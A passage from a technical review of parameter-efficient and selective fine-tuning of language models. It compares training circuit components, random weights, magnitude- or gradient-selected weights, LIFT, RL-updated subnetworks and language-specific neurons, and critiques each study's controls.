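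Training all components worked just as well as masked training, with an average gain of 7.5 points compared with 7.2. The two never differed by more than 1.2 points, about as much as results varied between random seeds. The choice of token mattered more than the choice of components. Prakash and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that takes the first token where the two solutions differ, even if it is only a comma. Switching from that rule to the pivotal token raised the average gain from 3.2 to 7.2 points with the mask, and from 4.8 to 7.5 without it.

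The mask didn't reduce side effects either. After training on pivotal tokens, scores on the humanities and science parts of MMLU, on general trivia and on TruthfulQA changed by −0.6 to +2.0 points, with or without the mask. With the cruder rule, the mask seemed to help in one case, where Gemma-2-9B's trivia score fell by 4.0 points without it and 0.4 with it.

Training every component works as well as training only the masked set, so the mask isn't needed for the accuracy gain. It could still be useful to someone who wants to change very few weights, if training a random set of the same size would improve accuracy much less. Prakash and colleagues didn't train a random set for comparison.

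The set is also less sparse than the percentages suggest, because they count a neuron and a whole query head as one component each, even though a head has far more weights. In Gemma-2-2B, the mask selected an average of 180 of the 208 query heads. In each of the other three models, it selected more than a third of the query heads. A random control would therefore have to include as many heads as the mask selected.

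The LoRA column is a weaker comparison. Prakash and colleagues trained LoRA on the original training problems instead of the token pairs, because they considered the pairs part of their own method and too few for LoRA. The difference between the columns therefore reflects the data and the loss as well as the choice of weights. LoRA also seems to have suited these data poorly in some models. Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B got worse at the task at five of the eight learning rates they tried. They report no full fine-tuning on the original problems.

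All the test problems come from the same 100 templates as the training problems, so the gains show that the models got better at familiar problems with new names and numbers, but not necessarily at mathematics more widely. Gemma-2-2B, which started out worst, gained 16.8 points from LoRA and 11.4 from the masked method. This is consistent with the idea that a model that lacks a skill needs more than a stronger version of its existing circuit, but it is only one model, and the two methods used different data.

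### Giving more rank to the layers that change

Wang and colleagues used their own findings differently. LoRA's rank sets the size of the matrices it trains, and engineers usually choose one rank for the whole model. CircuitLoRA, Wang and colleagues' method, varies it by layer:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task, and extract its circuit before and after.
2. Add up the changes in edge scores for each layer, and pick the five layers with the largest totals.
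3. Start again from the original model, with a high rank in those five layers and a low rank in the others.

The control, RandomLoRA, gives the high rank to five random layers. The next table shows accuracy averaged over nine arithmetic tasks for Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. Each result is also averaged over five runs.

| Method | Rank | Weights trained | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | – | 100% | 87.1% |
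| LoRA | 8 | 0.44% | 84.4% |
| LoRA | 16 | 0.88% | 86.3% |
| LoRA | 32 | 1.75% | 88.5% |
| RandomLoRA | 32 in five layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 84.8% |
| CircuitLoRA | 32 in five layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 88.7% |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.46% over standard LoRA, which matches the gap in points between CircuitLoRA and LoRA with rank 16. CircuitLoRA also did slightly better than LoRA with rank 32 while training less than half as many weights. Its lead over RandomLoRA is larger, at 4.0 points, and it did better than RandomLoRA on all nine tasks, which suggests that the choice of layers matters.

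The learning rates make that conclusion less certain. Wang and colleagues trained the five chosen layers at a rate between 0.0002 and 0.0006, depending on the task, and the other layers always at 0.0003. They don't say which rates RandomLoRA used. CircuitLoRA's biggest advantage was on number sequences, where it scored 92.2% to RandomLoRA's 81.7% and its chosen layers trained at twice the rate of the rest. It is also odd that extra rank in five random layers improved rank-8 LoRA by only 0.4 points, when doubling the rank in every layer improved it by 1.9. Tuning each method separately over the same set of learning rates would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of layers.

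In a second comparison, CircuitLoRA averaged 89.7%, against 87.3% for RandomLoRA. A further problem here is that the described ranks don't match the reported share of weights trained. Wang and colleagues describe using rank 64 in five layers and rank 32 elsewhere, which would train about 2.1% of the weights. But they report training 1.42%, which is less than LoRA with rank 32 everywhere and fits ranks of 64 and 16.

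Even if the choice of layers explains the whole advantage, CircuitLoRA requires fine-tuning the model once beforehand. A simpler rule could also use that first run, for example by giving more rank to the layers whose weights changed most. An existing method, AdaLoRA, adjusts the ranks during training and needs no circuit. Wang and colleagues used it to study how circuits change, but these tables don't compare it with CircuitLoRA.

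To partly avoid the first fine-tuning run, they chose the layers for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 by merging the circuits for addition and subtraction with those for multiplication and division. This reached 65.5%, compared with 67.2% for the two-step task's own circuit, 62.3% for random layers and 61.1% for LoRA with rank 16. An engineer who already has circuits for simpler skills might therefore be able to reuse them.

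### Circuits against random components on the same data

CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and using circuits, provides the most direct test. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), its developers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 examples from BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. In separate runs, they trained the 30% of components that a circuit method ranked highest, a random 30%, and the whole model. They used the same examples, learning rate and number of passes through the data each time.

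The table compares three circuit methods. EAP is the version of EAP-IG that uses the gradient at a single point, and IBCircuit learns a mask over the model's components. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better, and it was 11.05 before training.

| Circuit method | Accuracy: circuit | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: whole model | Perplexity: circuit | Perplexity: random | Perplexity: whole model |
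|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% | 14.1 | 13.8 | 22.0 |

At best, training the circuit beat training a random set of components by three points, or nine questions out of 300. Across the 16 combinations of selection method and model that Seth and colleagues tested, random sets scored an average of 0.1 points higher than circuits. Training only the circuit protected the model's general ability to predict text, but training only a random set protected it about as well. This matches outcome A in the invented example at the start, where training fewer components helped regardless of which ones.

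BoolQ may be easy to improve by training any part of the model. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 41.3% under the scoring used here, which is worse than guessing, but 75.5% with a standard evaluation tool. Fine-tuning may mostly have taught it to answer in the expected form, which many sets of components could probably learn. Each result also comes from one random seed. A task that requires new computation, like Wang and colleagues' arithmetic, would better test whether it matters which components are trained.

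The same kind of ranking made a large difference when Seth and colleagues deleted components instead of training them. They removed 30% of the model's heads and MLP blocks, starting with the lowest-ranked. With IBCircuit's ranking, the model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy on BoolQ, compared with 51.9% after random removal. With EAP-IG's ranking it kept only 57.1%, even though EAP-IG's circuit scored well on a patching test of how fully it accounts for the model's behaviour. Across ten ranking methods, those with better patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (a correlation of −0.78). This is one model and one task, but it shows that a circuit can score well on patching and still be a poor guide to which components can be removed.

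### Most circuits aren't specific to one skill

Circuits may tie with random sets partly because circuits consist largely of parts the model uses for everything. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt performance on that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks they studied, and 14 of those were whole MLP blocks.

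The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. Circuits from EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.56. Circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and RelP, another gradient-based method, had an overlap of only 0.23. Two engineers who fine-tune "the circuit" for addition could therefore be training largely different components if they used different methods to find it.

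Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons, depending on the method. But the neurons varied from one example to the next. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from the units that appeared in the circuits of at least half its examples. These shared units made up 78% to 89% of a typical example's circuit for heads and MLP blocks, but only 4% to 5% for neurons.

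Prakash and colleagues' masks combine neurons with heads, so they may have both problems. The number of neurons selected in Gemma-2-9B varied a lot between runs (649 ± 449). Selecting neurons alone might target a skill more precisely, but Li and Subramani's evidence comes from removing neurons, so it doesn't show that training them would work better than training random ones.

### When the important heads are the wrong ones to amplify

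A component can matter to a skill and still be a bad one to strengthen. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found this in *Failure by Interference* when they tried to correct a simple coding error. Given a line such as "print(str(str(245", a model should close all three parentheses. They tested seven models on lines that needed one to four closing parentheses. GPT-2 XL was always right when a line needed one or two but never when it needed three or four.

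Rai and colleagues looked for attention heads that favoured the right number of parentheses even when the full model didn't. They applied the logit lens to each head's output and ranked the heads by how reliably they promoted the correct token. One head in CodeLlama-7B was almost always right, while the whole model averaged 96%. Their method, RASTEER, multiplies the output of the top-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, without training any weights. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on three and four parentheses, and the model stayed accurate on one and two.

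For comparison, they ranked heads by activation patching and amplified the top ones. This worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters, but it failed on the four-parenthesis task in the three smaller versions of GPT-2. Patching also gives high scores to heads that do intermediate work such as moving information from one token to another, and amplifying these can disrupt later steps. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying the ten most reliable heads gave about 100% accuracy, but also amplifying five of the intermediate heads reduced accuracy to 4%.

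The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Rai and colleagues ran patching only on prompts that a model already completed correctly. No version of GPT-2 ever got four parentheses right, so patching had no examples of the task that needed fixing, whereas the reliability ranking used the correct answers for all four versions. This can't fully explain the failures, because GPT-2 XL had the same disadvantage and patching still found useful heads there. But it is a limitation of looking for a circuit in a model that lacks the skill. Prakash and colleagues avoid it by learning their mask from the model's mistakes.

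More than one set of heads can also produce high accuracy. In Pythia-6.9B, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each brought it to about 100%. The main experiments didn't include randomly chosen heads, so they don't show how unusual such sets are.

When Rai and colleagues amplified 20 heads, the side effects were small. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, CodeLlama-7B fell from 30.5% to 29.9% and Llama 2-7B rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. The researchers also applied the method to arithmetic, where Pythia-6.9B improved from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication, but Llama-3-8B, already good at addition, gained only two points on it. The parentheses prompts all followed a few fixed templates, which Rai and colleagues warn may exaggerate how well the method works.

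### Improving a skill by removing heads

If some components interfere with a skill, removing them could improve it without any training. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for attention heads like this in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. They silenced each head in turn on a set of examples and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried every combination of up to three of those ten and tested the best combination on new examples.

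Removing the chosen heads improved accuracy in all 12 reported combinations of model and task. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5% in SmolLM3 and from 68.0% to 74.3% in Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the other gains were between one and three points. Accuracy was measured on new examples that played no part in choosing the heads, so lucky selection can't explain the larger gains. But the heads were found by trial and error, like trying every layer for a steering vector, so the results show that useful places to intervene exist without showing that a circuit method would find them.

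Nguyen and colleagues also explain mathematically how training could produce a head that is better removed. Suppose a model learns two equally common tasks, and both inputs contain a number $U$ that is either 1 or −1. The first task should ignore $U$, and the second should add $aU$ to the answer. If the model adds $wU$ in both cases, its average squared errors from this feature are

$$w^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (a-w)^2.$$

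The sum is smallest at $w = a/2$, where each error is $a^2/4$. Nguyen and colleagues proved that in a simplified attention model, gradient descent can concentrate this compromise in one head. Removing that head sets $w$ to 0, which eliminates the error on the first task but quadruples the error on the second. Their main results give accuracy only on the task each set of heads was chosen to improve, so they don't show whether the real models got worse at anything else.

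## Fine-tuning random, large-magnitude or high-gradient weights

Finding a circuit takes effort, so it is worth doing only if training the circuit gives better results than training weights chosen by a rule that takes almost no effort to apply. On an easy task, training Seth and colleagues' circuits worked no better than training random components. Researchers have tested several such rules for choosing individual weights. The simplest is to choose at random, which often works as well as training the whole model.

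Like SalUn, each rule produces a mask $m$, and training changes only the weights with $m_{ij}=1$. If $W_{ij}$ is a weight and $g^{(n)}_{ij}$ is the gradient of the loss for that weight on example $n$ of $N$, the rules are:

- random: set $m_{ij}=1$ with probability $p$;
- magnitude: keep the weights with the largest $|W_{ij}|$;
- gradient: keep those with the largest $\left|\frac1N\sum_n g^{(n)}_{ij}\right|$;
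- Fisher information: keep those with the largest $\frac1N\sum_n \big(g^{(n)}_{ij}\big)^2$.

The first two need no data. The other two need a pass over some training examples. (Strictly, Fisher information averages over answers drawn from the model, but researchers usually substitute the answers in the training data.)

Here is an invented weight matrix with its gradients on two examples:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2&0\\0.3&0.1&0\\0&0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad
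g^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.4&0\\0.1&0.9&0.2\\0.5&0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad
g^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.4&0\\0.1&-0.9&0.2\\0.5&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If only two of the nine weights can change, the rules choose as follows.

| Rule | Weights chosen | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | – |
| Magnitude | Top left, bottom right | 0.6, 0.5 |
| Gradient | Bottom left, top middle | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Fisher information | Centre, bottom left | 0.81, 0.25 |

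The two examples give the centre weight gradients of opposite sign. These cancel when averaged, but their squares do not, so the weight ranks first by Fisher information and joint last by average gradient.

### How few random weights are enough

In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) fine-tuned randomly chosen weights in three sizes of OPT, an older family of language models. They chose the weights only from the query and value matrices of the attention blocks, and used 1,000 training examples for each of 11 language tasks. The table shows average scores, and percentages are shares of the whole model.

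| Model | All weights | LoRA | 0.1% random | 0.01% random | 0.001% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 62.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| OPT-13B | 75.8 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their weights tuned, but the number of weights was about the same. Tuning roughly 130,000 weights, which is 0.1% of the smallest model, 0.01% of the middle one and 0.001% of the largest, brought each model within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning. Tuning a tenth as many left the two smaller models 1.8 and 3.5 points short.

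With more training data, more weights need to be tuned. On MultiRC, a reading test, tuning 0.01% of OPT-1.3B's weights on 1,000 examples gave a slightly higher score than tuning all of them (68.8 against 67.6). With the full set of about 27,000 examples, tuning 0.01% gave 74.5 and tuning all of them gave 81.2.

Xu and Zhang also got lower scores when they trained whole columns of each matrix instead of scattered weights, and those scores fell faster as the number of trained weights shrank. The random heads and neurons used as controls in earlier experiments are structured sets too, so a localized set of heads that beats random heads might still do worse than the same number of scattered weights.

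### Why the learning rate has to rise

Earlier researchers had mostly treated random masking as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang found that it needs a much higher learning rate. These are the best learning rates for Llama 2-7B on SST-2, the task of judging whether a film review is positive.

| Weights trained | Best learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.000001 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 95.4% |
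| 0.1% | 0.001 | 95.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 95.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 95.5% |

To see why, suppose a model's output is the sum of 10,000 weights, and training has to raise it by 1. Each weight needs to rise by 0.0001 if all of them can change, but by 0.01 if only 100 can. The gradient for each weight is the same in both cases, so at the same learning rate, training 100 weights moves the output a hundredth as far per step as training all of them.

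The smaller set can also tolerate a higher rate. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent on $k$ of these weights is stable as long as the learning rate is below $2/k$. That limit is 0.0002 for 10,000 weights and 0.02 for 100. Xu and Zhang proved a more general version for linear regression with $n$ examples, where the limit is

$$\eta < \frac{2n}{\lambda_1}.$$

$\lambda_1$ measures the largest curvature of the loss along the trainable weights. When a random share $p$ of the weights is trainable, $\lambda_1$ is close to $p$ times its value for the full model, so the highest stable learning rate grows roughly as $1/p$. They also proved that the solution moves farther from the starting point as $p$ shrinks.

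Their measurements in OPT agree with both results. Sparser masks gave a flatter loss, and the trained weights ended up farther from their starting values, even though fewer weights had changed. Models trained at too low a rate kept improving when trained for longer, so the low rate slowed training rather than leading it to a worse solution. A random control that uses the learning rate from full fine-tuning will therefore look much worse than it is.

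These experiments show that a mask doesn't need to be selected to match full fine-tuning on such tasks. They didn't include masks chosen by magnitude or gradient, though, so a selected mask might still do better than a random one.

### Large weights after rank reduction

In *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a selection rule that did better. LIFT computes the closest approximation $W'$ of a low rank $r$ to each weight matrix, then trains the original weights at the positions where $|W'_{ij}|$ is largest, about 5% of the model.

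In the toy matrix above, the best rank-1 approximation keeps the block of four weights in the top left corner and sets the bottom-right weight to zero. The magnitude rule chose that weight, 0.5, because it is large. LIFT instead chooses 0.6 and 0.3, because both belong to the strongest pattern in the matrix. In the MLP blocks of the real models examined, typically only about 5% of the weights LIFT chose were also among those with the largest original magnitudes.

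Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on arithmetic and tested it on seven sets of problems. LIFT averaged 73.7%, compared with 72.8% for training all weights, 72.6% for training only the largest weights and 71.8% for training only those with the largest gradients. In a separate comparison on school word problems, with three models and four random seeds, LIFT also beat random selection by what they describe as a large margin. But in describing that comparison, they don't mention tuning the random mask's learning rate separately. LIFT also recomputes its mask during training, so it can change more than 5% of the weights over a whole run.

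The selected weights matter to the original model. When Liu and colleagues added a little random noise to them, LLaMA-2-7B stopped completing "Madrid is located in the country of" with "Spain", and the arithmetic accuracy of a fine-tuned version fell towards zero. The same noise had little effect on weights chosen by the other rules. Unlike in many of the experiments on heads and layers, the weights that were important to the model were also useful to train.

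LIFT may also reduce side effects. After training on arithmetic, LLaMA-3-8B scored over 10% higher on commonsense questions with LIFT than with full fine-tuning, and almost 20% higher than with LoRA. This comparison did not include a random mask, so training fewer weights could account for some of the benefit.

### The weights that reinforcement learning changes

LIFT was designed for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model usually generates its own answers and training favours those that earn a reward. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning, including preference-training methods such as DPO. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, compared with 85% or more in supervised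 fine-tuning. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were scattered through nearly every matrix.

To test whether training those weights alone was enough, they started again from the original model and trained only the weights that had changed in the first run. With DPO, the model averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3% for full training. With PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards individual steps of reasoning, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%. The retrained weights were almost identical to those from full training.

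This experiment can't show that the subset is better to train than any other. The frozen weights had ended the first run close to their starting values, so freezing them should make little difference. Training a different subset might have worked equally well, but Mukherjee and colleagues' main experiments didn't test a random subset of the same size. Researchers also can't skip the first run, because they have to complete it to learn which weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest reusing part of a subset across runs. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, against 37% expected by chance.

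The figure of 5% to 30% also depends on how precisely the model stores its weights. Most of these models use bfloat16, a compact number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest change that registers at roughly $|w|/256$ for a weight $w$. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.005 needs to move by only 0.00002. Reinforcement learning uses low learning rates, so many weights move by less than their threshold.

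Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, confirmed that numerical precision hides many of the weight changes. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Using a measure suited to bfloat16, they found that reinforcement learning had changed 8% to 64% of the weights, depending on the model. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that this share grows as training continues.

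Zhu and colleagues argue that precision isn't the whole explanation, because separate runs on different data tend to change the same weights. Some of that overlap could come from the storage format, since small weights cross the threshold more easily in every run. But when they rearranged the weights of two layers without changing what the model computes, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. So the structure of the original matrices seems to influence which weights change.

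They then used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several masks. Training progressed most slowly with the mask containing the half of the weights that LIFT's rule ranked highest. It stayed closest to full training, with comparable final accuracy, when the mask combined the other half with the small-magnitude weights, about 70% of the model in total. They also tested a random mask of that size, but a test that lets 70% of the weights train is easy for any selection rule to pass.

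The weights that were best to train in Liu and colleagues' supervised experiments were the worst to train in Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments. The two studies used different models and mask sizes, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the same "important weights" suit every kind of training.

### Random masks in reinforcement learning

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, ran the comparison with random weights that Mukherjee and colleagues' main experiments lacked. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically, using 20 random masks that each selected 1% of the weights to train. Nearly all the masks matched or beat full training, even though any two shared only about 1% of their weights.

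Performance held up when as few as roughly 0.05% of the weights were trained, but collapsed below about 0.01%. The learning rate again had to rise as fewer weights were trained, from 0.000001 for full training to 0.0001 for 1% of the weights and 0.001 for 0.1%. Training weights only in the first or last layer did worse than training the same number chosen at random.

The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can match the full network when trained alone. Research on that hypothesis usually removes the other weights. Here they remain in the model and contribute to its output, so the trainable weights only have to adjust a model that already has most of the required abilities. This makes it more plausible that many different subnetworks are winning tickets.

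Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. Reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour only slightly at each step, and they estimate that about 44 directions in weight space account for nearly all of the relevant change. If each direction involves many weights, a random subset much larger than 44 can probably reproduce it. This theory explains why different masks succeed but not where they start to fail, since 0.01% of the smaller model's weights is still about 49,000, over a thousand times the estimated number of directions.

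The training runs were short, at 100 to 150 steps, and models collapsed more often with random masks than with full training. The experiments didn't include training a selected 1% of weights, so a selected mask might still train more reliably than a random one or succeed with fewer weights.

### Choosing layers by the kind of change

Sometimes the task itself suggests where to train. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted trained models to data that differed from their original training data. They found that the best layers to train depended on how the data differed. For corrupted images, training only the first few layers worked best, whereas the usual practice was to train the last few. Across seven tasks and three kinds of change, training a suitable subset of layers matched or beat the usual approaches.

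Blur or noise changes the input but not the meaning of the categories. If the first layers learn to compensate, the later layers can work as before. Training the whole model on a small new dataset could instead overwrite features that are still useful. The same study includes a proof that, in an idealized two-layer network, training the first layer can work better than training both.

This is a way to choose where to intervene, but it relies on knowing how the data changed rather than on scoring components inside the model. A rule such as "train the early layers" is therefore hard to apply to a different problem.

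### The dispute over language-specific neurons

Many neurons in multilingual models respond mainly to text in one language or a few related ones. Training those neurons might improve a model's performance in a language it handles badly. Two studies compared this with training random neurons and reached opposite conclusions.

Both found language-specific neurons with LAPE (Language Activation Probability Entropy). For each neuron, LAPE measures how often it is active on text in each language $k$, rescales these frequencies to shares $q_k$ that add up to 1, and computes

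$$-\sum_k q_k \log q_k.$$

A low score means the neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages. With three languages, a neuron with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.64, while one with equal shares scores 1.10.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English and tested them in other languages. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy was 80.5% in Vietnamese, 75.0% in Hindi and 70.0% in Urdu before they targeted any language neurons. After they trained the English neurons, the target language's neurons or both, accuracy was 80.1% to 80.2% in Vietnamese, 74.9% in Hindi and 69.8% to 70.0% in Urdu. Training random neurons gave similar results.

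This design made it unlikely that the choice of neurons would affect the results. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the final classifier, which could be enough to learn the task without training the neurons. They did not train on task examples in the target languages, because they were testing whether a skill learned in English would transfer. Their learning rate for XNLI was 0.000001, which is very low for LoRA and may have left the selected neurons almost unchanged.

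*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel et al., 2025) trained three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens of text in each of 12 languages, including Welsh, Georgian and Nepali. It updated only the weights attached to a language's neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were 74 million weights for Welsh (0.9% of the model) and 14 million for Georgian (0.2%).

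Training these neurons gave better average results on translation, reading and topic classification in the target languages than LoRA or training random neurons, all MLP blocks or the whole model. Llama's average score on general tests was 63.1% before training and 63.0% after. Of the alternatives, only IA³, which trains about half a million scaling factors, preserved general abilities as fully, while training random neurons preserved them less well.

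Gurgurov and colleagues compared the language-specific neurons with an equal number of random ones, but they spread the random neurons evenly through the model, whereas most language-specific neurons were in the upper layers. Some of the benefit could therefore come from training upper layers, regardless of which neurons are selected there. They also trained both sets at the same learning rate, which may not have been the best rate for the random neurons. Drawing random neurons from the same layers as the language-specific ones and tuning their learning rate would show how much the language scores contribute.

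The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of language neurons. Mondal and colleagues asked whether these neurons help carry a skill from English into another language, while Gurgurov and colleagues asked whether training them is a good way to teach a model more of the language itself. The evidence for the second use is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show whether the benefit comes from choosing the right neurons or only the right layers.

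### When a random subset should be enough

Fine-tuning a random subset of weights should work as well as fine-tuning a selected one when many different weight changes would produce the desired behaviour, the subset is large enough to contain one of them, and the learning rate is high enough to reach it. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model on a modest dataset often meets all these conditions.

The second condition fails when very few weights are trained. A random set of only a few thousand trainable weights may be unable to make all the necessary changes, or may have to move so far that training becomes unstable. Selection has more potential to help at these sizes, although neither random-masking study tested whether selected weights would succeed where random ones failed. Harder tasks and larger datasets require more trainable weights.

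Training more random weights won't prevent side effects. Suppose the toy model has a second output that is the sum of the first 5,000 weights and should stay the same. Training all 10,000 weights to raise the first output by 1 also raises the second by 0.5. Training 100 random weights does the same on average, because about 50 of them count toward the second output and each moves 100 times as far as when all the weights are trained. Choosing all 100 from the other 5,000 leaves the second output unchanged.

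The same holds approximately whenever the model responds linearly to small changes in its weights. Let $J$ contain the gradients of the outputs that training should change, with one row per output and one column per weight, and let $J'$ contain the gradients of the outputs that should stay the same. If training makes the smallest change to the weights that shifts the first set by $\Delta$, it shifts the second set by

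$$J'J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}\Delta.$$

Training only a large random share $p$ of the weights multiplies both $J'J^\top$ and $JJ^\top$ by about $p$, and the two factors cancel. Training a random subset therefore has about the same side effects as full training, provided both learn the new behaviour equally well. In practice, it often does less damage, but when both use the same learning rate, this may be partly because training the subset changed the model less.

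A selected mask can reduce $J'J^\top$ more than $JJ^\top$ only if the selection rule depends on what should stay the same. Magnitude masks don't meet this condition, and neither do gradient or Fisher masks computed only on the new task. LAPE meets it indirectly, by excluding neurons that are active in many languages. This may be why training its neurons preserved general abilities better than training random ones did.
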